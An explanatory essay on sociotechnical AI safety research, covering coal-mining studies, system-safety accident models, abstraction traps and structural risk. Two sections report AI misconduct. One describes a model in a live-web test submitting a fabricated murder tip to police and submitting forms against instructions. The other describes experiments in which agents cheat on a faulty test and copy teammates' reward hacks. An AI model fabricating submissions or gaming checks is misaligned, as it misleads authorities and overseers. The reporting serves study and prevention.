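# Sociotechnical Research Agendas for AI

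## What a sociotechnical research agenda is

A research agenda is a published list of questions that its authors think others should work on. It usually gives reasons for working on them and sometimes comes with funding. A sociotechnical research agenda for artificial intelligence (AI) covers risks that arise from institutions, markets and people as well as from AI models.

An employer might use a model to score job applicants' CVs, then have a recruiter interview the applicants with the highest scores. Some questions about this arrangement concern only the model, such as whether it scores equally qualified men and women differently, or whether rewording a sentence changes an applicant's score. An engineer with access to the model and suitable test data can answer these questions without talking to the employer.

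Other questions require studying how hiring works in practice. Recruiters may overrule the scores freely, or they may have stopped reading the CVs that score badly. Applicants may learn what the model rewards and rewrite their CVs, and some may give up applying. The employer or the firm that sold the model may be legally responsible for an unfair rejection, or in practice nobody may be held responsible.

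A sociotechnical system is a technology together with the people, organisations and rules through which it has its effects. According to *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024), a reading list from the American research institute Data & Society, how safe a technology is in use depends on bureaucracy, human labour, social convention and power as well as on its design. Technical safety work has the narrower aim of making an AI model itself more reliable, better understood or better aligned with what people intend. It includes testing a CV-screening model for bias but not finding out whether recruiters still read the low-scoring CVs, although the answer may matter just as much to the applicants.

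### The coal mines

The word "sociotechnical" comes from a study of British coal mining. In 1949 coal was the country's chief source of power, but the newly nationalised mines were doing badly. Trist (1981), in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, recalled that productivity had not risen in step with mechanisation, that men were leaving for factory jobs, and that absenteeism among those who stayed averaged 20%.

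Eric Trist worked at the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations in London. Ken Bamforth, a trainee there and former miner, visited his old colliery in South Yorkshire and found a seam being worked in an unusual way. Small groups swapped jobs and shifts among themselves with little supervision. Absence and accident rates were low, and productivity was high. The area's general manager had devised the technical scheme, but the miners had proposed how to staff it. They told the researchers that they had adapted the practice from the days before mechanization.

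Before mechanisation, a small team dug coal by hand and did every part of the job together. Mechanisation introduced the "longwall", a very long coal face worked by a large workforce over three shifts, with one task per man. Trist and Bamforth described the consequences in a 1951 article. *Sociotechnical Systems*, a Talking About Organizations podcast episode on that article, recounts that no team could see the whole job any more, miners fought and blamed one another, and the mines needed extra layers of management because managers could no longer observe the entire operation. The new machinery disappointed because it had broken up the groups that used to coordinate the work.

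The South Yorkshire miners had shown that the same technology could be used with different forms of organisation, whereas engineers had assumed that a technology dictates the organisation around it. Trist concluded that economic performance and job satisfaction both depended on how well the equipment and the social organisation fitted each other, and that studying the two separately was no longer enough.

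But that seam was a weak test, because its shorter coal faces differed from the usual longwall in technique as well as organisation. A later comparison came closer to isolating the effect of organisation. *Alternative Work Organizations*, revised from two chapters of a 1963 book by Trist, Higgin and colleagues, compares two longwall faces at neighbouring pits, in the same seam and with the same cutting technology. On the conventional face, 14 groups each did a single task and were paid separately. On the "composite" face, all the men shared their pay equally, rotated between tasks and organised themselves.

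| | Conventional face | Composite face |
|---|---|---|
| Face workers | 38 | 41 |
| Separate pay groups | 14 | 1 |
| Shifts missed through absence | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Time spent on work outside the production cycle | 32% | under 1% |
| Output as a share of estimated potential | 78% | 95% |

Most of the extra work on the conventional face came from one group making work for another. For instance, the men who cut the coal were paid by the yard, so they did not much mind leaving some of it for the next group to dig out.

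Trist and colleagues warned that comparing a single pair of coal faces could show which method did better but not by how much, and they expected the better conventional faces to outproduce the weaker composite ones. Pay differed as well as teamwork, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. According to Allsop and Wray, in *The Rise and Fall of Autonomous Group Working in the British Coal Mining Industry*, the groups kept their autonomy through a series of changes to pay and machinery, and lost it only when managers imposed full automation, with surveillance that made the work visible to managers.

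The Tavistock researchers also drew up what amounted to an early sociotechnical agenda. As Trist lists its tasks, they wanted to:

- develop the concept itself
- find methods for analysing how technologies and forms of organisation relate
- look for criteria for the best match between the two
- improve the match in real workplaces
- measure the outcomes
- spread the improvements

They thought this work was necessary at the level of the work group, the whole organisation and society at large. For the screening model, that would mean studying the recruiters who use the scores, the firm that employs them, and the labour market, where many employers may have bought the same product.

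### Where the system ends

A researcher who moves between these levels moves the system boundary, the line between what a study treats as part of the system and what it treats as surroundings. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) discusses self-driving cars, which illustrate this. A study of how such a car merges into a lane has to include the nearby drivers, because the car must predict what they will do. The same study can leave out the additional traffic that self-driving cars might create, even though a city's residents may care more about that. Andrus and colleagues call the distance between the social outcome that designers intend and what their technical methods achieve the "sociotechnical gap".

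Research fields draw the boundary in different places. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) describes safety researchers as asking whether a system can learn human preferences from behaviour, which spares the designer from judging which values are at stake in a particular setting. Fairness researchers, by contrast, start from criteria that institutions already use and try to translate them into a computational procedure. Both approaches exclude some matters before any data are collected. In a paper on Data & Society's reading list, Andrew Selbst and four co-authors advise designers to include social actors within the boundary, because a definition of fairness that ignores the setting can lead to ineffective or harmful interventions.

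### Two research communities

These habits belong to two groups of researchers who have often worked apart. The AI safety community came to the subject mainly through worry about highly capable future systems, while the AI ethics community came to it mainly through the fairness, accountability and transparency of systems already in use. For example, the news organisation ProPublica exposed racial bias in software used in decisions about pretrial detention. Andrus and colleagues see human extinction as the defining danger for safety research and inequality as the defining danger for fairness research.

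Effective altruism and longtermism, two ideas from moral philosophy, have shaped the safety community in particular. AlgorithmWatch is critical of both. Its *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) defines effective altruism as an evidence-based approach to doing good that its followers usually combine with impartial calculation. It defines longtermism as the view that the far-future effects of our actions, such as a change in the probability of extinction, should take priority over present concerns when we make decisions.

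The communities also publish in different places. Ethics researchers have two main conferences, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). Safety researchers have no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to safety and often share new work as preprints and blog posts. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) therefore had to use different kinds of sources, comparing 1,770 papers from the two ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers from an earlier review and from the websites of laboratories and individual researchers. One of the two researchers labelled the risks in every paper from its title and abstract.

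Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity dominated the ethics papers. Safety papers dealt most often with badly specified systems and with the difficulty of monitoring what a model is doing. Some concerns appeared almost only in one group, such as algorithmic management at work in ethics papers and self-improving AI agents in safety papers. Both groups wrote about opaque models, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance, though with different aims. Ethics researchers mostly wanted governance to settle who is liable for harm, while safety researchers more often wanted it to keep systems technically reliable.

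Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that the two bodies of work grew more alike over time, mostly through safety papers moving towards ethics. Some of this convergence may be superficial. They note that AI writing tools could be making scientific prose more uniform.

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either the safety or the ethics community. 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two. These numbers probably overstate the separation. They sorted papers by keyword, and by their own count 51% of the authors with at least two papers had a mixed record. Conference proceedings also exclude the preprints and forums where much safety research appears.

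Those forums are central to how the safety community sustains itself, according to Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles. Ahmed and four colleagues set out the argument in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, which treats the community as a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. Ahmed also presented the work at a Stanford workshop in November 2023, which Valenzuela and Harding (2024), in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, summarise. The account has four parts:

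- **Online forums and career advice.** Members record what they know on sites such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. Moderators of the Alignment Forum admit contributions only from people they judge to be experts, so it works rather like a journal. Organisations such as 80,000 Hours advise newcomers on careers.
- **Forecasting.** Safety research rests on the expectation that much more capable AI is coming. Forecasts on platforms such as Metaculus give people a reason to join, especially when progress outruns the predictions.
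- **Research.** Much of it comes from staff at AI companies and at non-profit organisations that effective altruists fund, increasingly together with universities.
- **Prizes.** Competitions with large awards attract AI researchers from outside the community. Ahmed considered these less important than the rest.

In 2022 the Future Fund, a grant-maker tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, also strengthened the safety community by funding many organisations and projects. The community outlived the fund's collapse later that year. Ahmed and colleagues deliberately did not study other communities, so we cannot conclude from their work that ethics researchers lack similar infrastructure. At the workshop, though, Ahmed suggested that ethics researchers could use the safety community's efforts as a model. Valenzuela and Harding point to a risk of such cohesion, since a fairly homogeneous community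 may shut outsiders out of the conversation.

Whether sociotechnical work counts as AI safety depends partly on how "AI safety" is defined. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider a simple definition that includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. A study of recruiters and their low-scoring CVs would then qualify. But Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that this definition is in tension with how safety researchers and organisations think and talk about their own field.

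### What an agenda is for

Arguments over definitions have practical consequences, because newcomers and funders use lists of open questions to judge what counts as part of the subject. The best-known case is a technical safety paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which named five problems such as "reward hacking" (a system scoring well on its stated objective without doing what its designers wanted). Roytburg and Miller credit it with turning philosophical worries about superintelligence into a programme that engineers could work on, and they trace later research on controlling and interpreting models back to it. Their account is a historical sketch, and nobody can say how the field would have developed without the list.

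An agenda can also help with recruitment. Ahmed and colleagues open their paper with an imagined computer science student who joins a reading group, finds the forums, chooses a career in AI risk and ends up building language models at a technology company. Such a student needs to know what to work on, and an agenda conveniently provides a list of questions with reasons for pursuing them. Funders and prize organisers have a similar need because they must describe the work they will pay for before anyone can apply.

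Scholars, workshops, government bodies and company researchers all write sociotechnical research agendas. Among the scholars are Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, who made the case for a sociotechnical approach to safety in the journal *Science*. The Stanford workshop brought safety and ethics researchers together, and its report lists the evaluation of social impacts and the democratisation of AI among the topics that need more research. According to Data & Society, the US National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee urged the country's AI Safety Institute to cover broader societal concerns as well as model engineering, and called for federal help in building the empirical research base. Company researchers often publish their agendas as surveys of what existing safety tests fail to measure. Each of these groups has its own interests, and a company's researchers may not choose the questions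 that a regulator or a trade union would.

Anyone who writes, funds or judges a sociotechnical agenda has to work through much the same steps. They decide which questions need social research and read the existing lists of questions. They collect more questions from a wider group, rank them, and turn the best ones into feasible studies. Then they find money and people and, some years later, check whether any of the work made a difference.

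## Why a safe model can still be part of an unsafe system

A question about AI is more likely to need social research if tests of the model alone can't answer it. Engineers faced the same problem earlier with aircraft, reactors and medical machines. System safety, a branch of engineering, treats accidents as failures of a whole organisation and its controls, not only of individual parts. Its practitioners hold that a part can pass every test and still contribute to an accident.

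The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, is a standard example. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner investigated the accidents and reported that a deadly software error in the Therac-25 also existed in an earlier machine, the Therac-20, where separate hardware safeguards kept it from causing overdoses. The manufacturer had left those safeguards out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead.

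### Leveson's accident model

Conventional risk analysis breaks a system into parts, estimates how likely each part is to fail, and multiplies the probabilities. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) object that organisations often accept the manufacturer's own estimates, and that accidents can happen when no part has failed. Leveson's alternative, the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), treats safety as a matter of control. In this model, accidents happen when the people, organisations and devices that should keep a system within safe limits do not do so.

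For the employer that screens CVs with a model, an analysis could run as follows:

1. List the losses, meaning the outcomes that the system must avoid. One is the rejection of a well-qualified applicant for reasons that have nothing to do with the job.
2. Identify the hazards, which are states of the system that lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. A wrongly low score that nobody is in a position to correct is a hazard.
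3. Turn each hazard into a constraint on the system. For example, somebody with the power to overrule the scores must regularly read some of the low-scoring CVs.
4. Draw the controllers. A controller is anything that can act on another part, so the diagram includes the regulator, the employer, the recruiter and the firm that sells the model. It shows their control actions, such as setting a cut-off score, and the feedback they receive, such as complaints.
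5. Search the diagram for unsafe control. A controller may fail to act, take the wrong action, act at the wrong time, or stop too early or too late. Often the reason is late or missing feedback, which leaves the controller with a false picture of what is going on.
6. Change the system, preferably so that the hazard cannot arise at all. Failing that, add a control that brings the system back to a safe state.

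Suppose the model ranks CVs as specified, the recruiter interviews the top twenty applicants as instructed, and the vendor updates the model using data on how well the new employees perform. The data cover only people who got an interview, so nobody learns how the rejected applicants would have performed, and mistakenly low scores go undetected. Everyone is doing their job, but the way the parts interact causes harm. Testing the model before purchase could not reveal this harm, because it depends on what happens to the scores afterwards.

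Safety researchers disagree about whether adding controls helps. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are a normal product of complex systems, which suggests that extra controls could make a system less safe by adding complexity. Kroll and colleagues side with Leveson, who replies that added controls can help if engineers derive them from an explicit model of the system and keep checking them against it. Redesigning the system to remove a hazard avoids this problem because it can reduce both risk and complexity.

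How well STAMP applies to AI is also uncertain. Engineers have used it in several other industries to find hazards before accidents happened, but they usually start from a written specification of what each part should do, whereas an AI model learns much of its behaviour from examples. Kroll and colleagues worry that the vocabulary of safety engineering may be too limited to describe some social harms, and that people may assume a system is safe because its analysis is complete.

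### Dobbe's lessons for AI

Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology with a background in control engineering, made an early attempt to bring these ideas to AI. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) starts from the view that safety is an emergent property, one that belongs to the whole system and that nobody can find by inspecting the parts. Dobbe then takes seven lessons from Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* and interprets them for AI. In paraphrase, they are:

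- A system can be reliable without being safe, and safe without being reliable.
- Accidents involve the whole sociotechnical system, and a simple chain of events cannot describe them adequately.
- Probabilities may not be the best way to understand or communicate risk.
- Operators' errors are a product of the environment in which they work.
- Highly reliable software is not necessarily safe.
- Systems tend to drift towards higher risk, and good design can prevent or detect the drift.
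- Blame gets in the way of understanding how an accident happened.

The lesson about operators applies to a common safeguard in AI, the "human in the loop" who checks a system's output. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car failed to recognise a person with a bicycle and killed them. Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. Kroll and colleagues note that people who supervise automation without actively controlling it tend to lose track of the situation, and footage from inside the car showed that the driver was not always able to act as a backstop. They use the anthropologist Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when a larger system fails.

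Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, applied the same perspective to the International AI Safety Report, a review of the risks of general-purpose AI by a large group of experts. Kroll and colleagues draw on this response to argue that many methods called AI safety actually improve how well a model functions, and leave responsibility for safety with front-line developers and the people who use the product.

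### Five abstraction traps

Computer scientists routinely simplify a problem by leaving out details that seem irrelevant, a practice they call abstraction. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), Selbst and colleagues describe five "abstraction traps" that await designers who leave out the social setting. The examples here are illustrations:

- The framing trap is to study the model without the people and institutions that turn its output into a decision. A team might measure the accuracy of a risk score for defendants awaiting trial but never check whether judges follow it.
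- The portability trap is to reuse a system in a setting for which nobody designed it. A CV-screening model trained on a bank's past hires may work badly for a hospital.
- The formalism trap is to treat a mathematical definition as the full meaning of a social idea. A lender might call its model fair because error rates are equal across groups, even though applicants have no way to contest a refusal.
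- The ripple effect trap is to overlook how a technology changes the setting it enters. When a hospital introduces a chatbot that recommends medicines, checking its advice may become a large part of a nurse's job.
- The solutionism trap is to assume that the best answer must involve technology. A developer may work on making facial recognition more accurate for the police when the better choice would be not to use it.

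The formalism trap also has a mathematical side. Andrus and colleagues point out that some fairness criteria cannot be satisfied together, so somebody has to decide which matters more. They also warn that a research field can avoid the traps by postponing the social questions, which keeps its technical work tidy but leaves the risks in place.

The traps are a useful checklist, but they don't give researchers a way to decide how much of the surrounding system to study. A study could always include another institution, so researchers who try to avoid the framing trap completely will never finish. STAMP is more practical here because analysts start with a named loss and include only the parts of the system that can affect it. The choice of losses still matters a great deal, and engineers cannot make it alone.

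### What past disasters suggest about AI

Kroll and colleagues named their paper "Unsafe at Any AUC" after *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 book on the car industry. AUC, or "area under the curve", is a common measure of how well a model classifies things. Car makers had blamed crashes on drivers and roads, while Nader argued that the car's design was also responsible for what happened to people in and around it. Kroll and colleagues see a similar evasion in the AI industry. They review research on earlier disasters and identify six lessons that they think AI developers have not learned.

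| Problem | Past cases | Counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Poor perception of risk | Challenger, Three Mile Island | Developers treat a good benchmark score as proof of safety |
| Bad incentives | Boeing 737 MAX | Safety reviewers cannot veto a release |
| Permanent rush | Chernobyl, the submarine USS Scorpion | Companies ship test versions that others then build on |
| No bad news | Silicon Valley Bank, Facebook | Findings about harm go through lawyers and public relations staff |
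| Safe parts mistaken for a safe system | Chernobyl, many cybersecurity incidents | Filters stand in for oversight of the whole system |
| Passing the problem on | Uber crash, Air France flight 447, Chernobyl | Users and contractors carry the liability |

In most of these cases, somebody knew about the danger. Engineers repeatedly warned that the space shuttle Challenger's rockets might fail in the cold, but pressure at NASA and its contractor kept the warnings from stopping the launch. At Silicon Valley Bank, an internal stress test showed that rising interest rates could reduce the value of its bonds. The risk department responded by changing assumptions in its model, and about two and a half years later the bank collapsed after selling bonds at a loss.

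The cases cannot show how much each problem raises the risk, because Kroll and colleagues chose them for their bad outcomes. Plenty of organisations presumably rush their work or discourage people from reporting bad news without ever having a disaster. A better test would compare similar organisations that handle these problems differently, but the results would still be hard to interpret because, as Kroll and colleagues acknowledge, the absence of accidents does not prove that an organisation is safe.

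Their most encouraging example is site reliability engineering, which large internet companies use to keep their services running. Managers agree in advance on an "error budget", the amount of failure they will tolerate, and hold back new features once a service has used it up. They can override the rule, but doing so brings extra burdens, including a written review of what went wrong. So software companies can bind themselves to this kind of limit. But an outage costs the company money, whereas many harms from AI fall on outsiders, and structural risk can arise from companies' incentives without any accident.

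Kroll and colleagues are more sceptical about documentation and audits. Researchers have proposed many standard forms for recording where a dataset came from or what a model can and cannot do, but there is little research on whether these forms improve communication about risk, let alone safety. They can degenerate into what the accounting scholar Michael Power called "expensive but meaningless rituals". A company may produce just enough paperwork to comply, or so much that the important facts are impossible to find.

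They therefore prefer traceability to transparency. Transparency means disclosing information, while traceability means being able to follow a system's behaviour back to the decisions and requirements that produced it. An aircraft's flight recorder is useful because investigators know what they will do with the data. An audit's usefulness likewise depends on whether people act on its findings. If leaders release a product after it has failed an audit, the findings may still help a whistleblower, but only where whistleblowing works. Appointing an official critic has the same weakness, since experiments on teams have found that a devil's advocate has little effect when colleagues regard the role as a formality.

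Audits and documentation are therefore good subjects for a sociotechnical agenda. A researcher could, for example, follow several development teams and record whether anyone changed a decision because of what a form or audit contained.

### One false tip, analysed twice

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, during an automated test, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The tip, written as an eyewitness account, described a person "matching the description" near a street named on the police website. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes the company's explanation that the model was generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages.

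The incident is simple if viewed as a model fault. The model made up evidence and sent it to the police. The web page had not even described a suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Based on the transcript, Anthropic thought the model was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone, though it said further analysis could change its view. If the fault lies in the model, the remedy is better training, followed by tests of whether the model still sends invented claims to real websites. Anthropic said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely.

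A system analysis would begin with the possible losses, such as detectives wasting time on a false lead or a grieving family hearing about a witness who does not exist. The hazard is that an invented statement sits in a live tip system as though a real witness had sent it. Several parts of the system could have prevented or revealed this.

| Part of the system | How it worked | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
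| Test instructions | Barred logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive | Did not rule out submitting forms |
| Choice of web pages | Picked pages at random on the live internet | Allowed a police tip page |
| Tip form | Made name and contact details optional | Accepted a tip from no one |
| Spam filter | Flagged the tip, which never reached investigators | Did not alert anyone to its origin |
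| Anthropic's checks on its tests | Found the tip on 28 September | Took 72 days |

The form accepted anonymous tips, as a tip form should. Some witnesses will come forward only if they can stay anonymous, so requiring a name might deprive the police of genuine information. The instructions should have been tighter, but it is debatable whether the model disobeyed them, because that depends on whether a false murder tip counts as "destructive".

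The spam filter was the only safeguard that worked. Officials did not explain why it flagged the message, so it is unclear whether the filter would stop a more detailed one. The filter also gave the police no useful feedback; they learned of the incident only when Anthropic contacted them, and then found the tip in their records, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026).

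Anthropic stopped the automated testing when it discovered the tip but did not tell the police until 7 October, nine days later. Anthropic and the police met the next day, and the city's law department became involved, according to Fox 29's *AI-generated homicide tip to Philadelphia police went to spam folder*. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Anthropic also briefed the White House on the cases that involved government agencies and notified each agency. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that US officials then said AI companies must notify affected parties of such incidents.

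The system analysis leads to different repairs. Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It took some evaluations offline and dropped others. It also introduced measures to detect and block unintended actions, which stopped every reported case when the company reran those cases. This is a fairly weak test, since Anthropic already knew about them.

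A more careful model would also have prevented the false tip, so the incident does not show that the model was blameless. Tighter instructions might not have been enough. In another evaluation, Anthropic told Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final submission, but it still submitted forms several times because it expected another confirmation page. Keeping tests off the live internet protects the public from mistakes by any model Anthropic tests this way, including mistakes nobody has thought of, whereas retraining Haiku 4.5 would not prevent mistakes by the next model.

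### Cheating that spreads among agents

The Philadelphia test involved one model working alone. Companies increasingly use teams of AI agents, models that plan and act with little human direction. These agents often build on each other's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) used 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents to study whether cheating spreads within such teams.

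The agents had to solve programming problems, but one of the tests of their code was faulty. Correct code would fail it, and the only way to pass was to write code aimed at the test, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code and accept the failure, or report the faulty test. In some experiments, the agents could read a record of their teammates' code, with labels showing whether the automated check had accepted it.

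| Situation | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team, first round, with an empty record | 33% |
| Record contained only honest work | 4% |
| Record contained an accepted cheat | 94% |
| Record contained a cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |

The 33% in the first round is puzzling because those agents had not yet seen anybody cheat. Vaid attributed it to one sentence in the teams' instructions, which told agents that the system would accept any code that passed the tests they could see. Of the 68 single agents that received this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of the 68 team agents that did not receive it.

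Another experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record. Going from none to one raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for one OpenAI model, from 9% to 86% for a second and from 17% to 58% for a third. Even when an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, about a third of the agents that saw those cheats later cheated too, perhaps because they still learned a method from the rejected code.

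Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. Cheating among the others rose from 11% in the first round after it was planted to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. When planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached only 12%.

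The evidence on whether cheating persists is mixed. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. The difference largely disappeared when a new agent took over with only written notes. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

The experiments make a good case that testing agents in isolation can badly underestimate how often they cheat at work. They do not show how often this happens in practice, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and used only programming problems with a faulty test. Testing a single agent can still reveal the problem if the test reproduces what the agent would see at work, since single agents that read the sentence about acceptance also cheated. Designing such a test requires knowing how the organisation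 shares and approves its agents' work. Vaid recommends that evaluations let agents see the graded work of others.

### When fixing the component is enough

Vaid's results also include the best evidence for focusing on the model. Claude Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, never cheated. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. A team of only such agents would presumably have had no cheating to spread.

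Relying on this would be risky, however. Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats from teammates far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did. Good behaviour in one setting may not carry over to another, and a company may change models several times a year. The faulty test was also part of the system, and fixing it would have removed the reason to cheat. A note admitting that the test was faulty was less effective, cutting copying from 86% to 44% for one model but only from 95% to 81% for another.

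Some faults need only a repair. Intel once sold processors with a flaw in how they divided numbers, which complete testing would have caught. Everyone agreed on what correct division was, the flaw was in the chip wherever customers used it, and people did not respond to the corrected chip in ways that brought the problem back. When all of these conditions hold, studying the surrounding organisation is unlikely to add much, except perhaps an explanation of why the testing was not done.

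In other cases, the fix is technical but finding the fault takes social knowledge. Kroll and colleagues describe a model that US health providers used to identify patients who needed extra care. The model estimated how ill people were from their past healthcare costs. Black patients spent less than others with equivalent conditions because of structural inequalities, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers had worried about bias and still missed this. An engineer could fix the model by having it predict a better measure of health, but only after someone understood why the costs differed.

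A repair may also solve one problem and worsen another. Researchers found that three major facial-recognition systems performed far worse on women of colour. More representative training data could help correct this, but more accurate recognition also makes surveillance more effective. Whether the change improves safety depends on which losses people want to avoid.

A weakness of the system approach is that people can nearly always blame the system after an accident, because every machine has an organisation around it. An explanation that fits every accident is not very informative. The approach is more convincing when it identifies a hazard in advance, or a repair that tests of the model would have missed. Anthropic made such a repair when it took the Philadelphia test off the live internet, but only after the event.

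One way to decide whether a question needs social research is to ask whether the harm would disappear if the model did its specified job perfectly. If it would, the question may belong mainly to engineers, provided they understand the setting well enough to write the right specification. A better model would not solve the problem if an applicant would still have nobody to appeal to after an unfair rejection.

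## Incentives, power and whose values count: the wider case and its critics

An employer can redesign its own hiring process, but some harms arise between organisations, and no single organisation can fix them. Suppose every large employer in a city buys the same CV-screening model. An employer that returns to reading each application will spend more on hiring than its competitors, so it may keep the model even if its managers think the scores are unfair. The political and economic case for sociotechnical research is about pressures like this, and about who sets an AI system's goals.

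### Accident, misuse and structure

By 2019, people who worked on AI policy commonly divided the risks of AI into accidents and misuse. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) added a third perspective, which it called structural. Structural risk is harm that comes from how AI changes incentives and relations between actors, and it can arise without an accident or ill intent.

| Type of risk | Example | What would have to change |
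|---|---|---|
| Accident | A self-driving car misreads its surroundings and crashes | The engineers' skill or caution |
| Misuse | A criminal uses faked audio or video for automated phishing | The criminal's motives or access to the tools |
| Structure | A country fears that AI can locate its hidden nuclear weapons, and escalates a crisis | The situation that all the countries are in |

Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. AI could help a country analyse surveillance data and track missiles and submarines that used to be safe from attack. A rival that expects to lose its weapons has a reason to escalate first, even if it only wants to defend itself. The fighting that follows might not involve AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe admit that nobody knows how plausible this scenario is. They compare it to the railways of 1914, whose interlocking timetables pushed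 European governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation. The railways worked as their designers intended, though historians still debate how much they contributed to the war.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe tell the categories apart by imagining a change in the behaviour of one person or organisation. If the danger would then be much smaller, the cause was probably an accident or misuse. If the danger would be about the same, because somebody else would have been pushed into the same choice, the cause is structural. They compare this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope was so steep may be more useful than asking what set it off.

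Incentives also affect how people build AI. After the fatal Uber crash in 2018, commentators first blamed the car's vision software. Investigations later showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had disabled it. They worried that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering closing the self-driving unit.

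The Uber case also shows that the categories overlap. The brake was oversensitive, the engineers made a dangerous choice, and the company pressured them to make it. Calling any one of these the "main" cause would be fairly arbitrary, so the three categories are probably more useful as questions to ask about every incident.

The remedies differ, though. Within a country, legislatures, regulators and courts can impose the same rules on all competitors, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe think the biggest obstacle is usually that regulators lack money and expertise. No authority can do this between countries. They quote the US defence official Bob Work, who expected his country to build autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage from their speed. Each side could reason the same way. Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore wanted social scientists and historians to join the engineers,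 since many of them study how bad outcomes happen without anybody wanting them.

### Lazar and Nelson's argument

Whose interests does the current structure serve? This is a central question for Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office. Their 2023 article in *Science*, *AI safety on whose terms?*, argues roughly as follows:

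1. Governments and companies are looking to the field of AI safety to deal with the dangers of advanced AI, and they are setting its research priorities now.
2. Advanced digital technologies, if left unchecked, serve power and profit at the expense of human rights, social justice and democracy. Lazar and Nelson base this on years of sociotechnical research, in a passage quoted by Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*.
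3. Making advanced AI safe includes protecting those values.
4. The prevailing technical agenda cannot answer some critical questions. Data & Society summarises these as how to hold AI companies accountable and how to govern a technology that could transform society.
5. So only a sociotechnical approach can truly limit the dangers.

When they wrote, the British government had just put £100 million into a taskforce on large AI models. Big companies were reportedly investing in safety research while cutting the trust and safety teams that dealt with harms from existing products.

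The fourth step is the least controversial. Even *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which covers technical research and not policy, describes technical solutions as necessary but not sufficient. The second step is a sweeping historical claim, and whether it holds depends largely on what "unchecked" means. Critics mostly reject the third step. Someone can agree that companies use technology to gain power and still think that "safety" is the wrong name for stopping them.

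Valenzuela and Harding report that Lazar, at the Stanford workshop later that year, called for deep technical work combined with an equally robust understanding of incentives and power. This suggests that he and Nelson did not mean the word "only" in their conclusion to dismiss technical work.

In May 2023, many AI researchers and executives signed a statement calling extinction risk from AI a global priority. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that a reckless or malicious person with AI's help could probably do whatever a rogue AI could, and much sooner. They also noted that the executives who signed were in the best position to use AI to gain wealth and power, and that the regulations these executives proposed could strengthen that position.

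They then argued that the executives among the signatories should shut down their data centres if existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, and that harms already happening should come first if such systems are still far off.

Neither half of the argument is decisive. Executives could believe the danger is near and still carry on, because a company that shuts down alone may leave the market to less careful rivals. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe this kind of structural problem. The other half depends on dangerous systems being far off, which was easier to believe in May 2023 than it is now. A further argument is stronger. Lazar and colleagues wanted institutions that reduce today's harms and can respond to new ones as people learn more, which would be useful whichever forecast is right.

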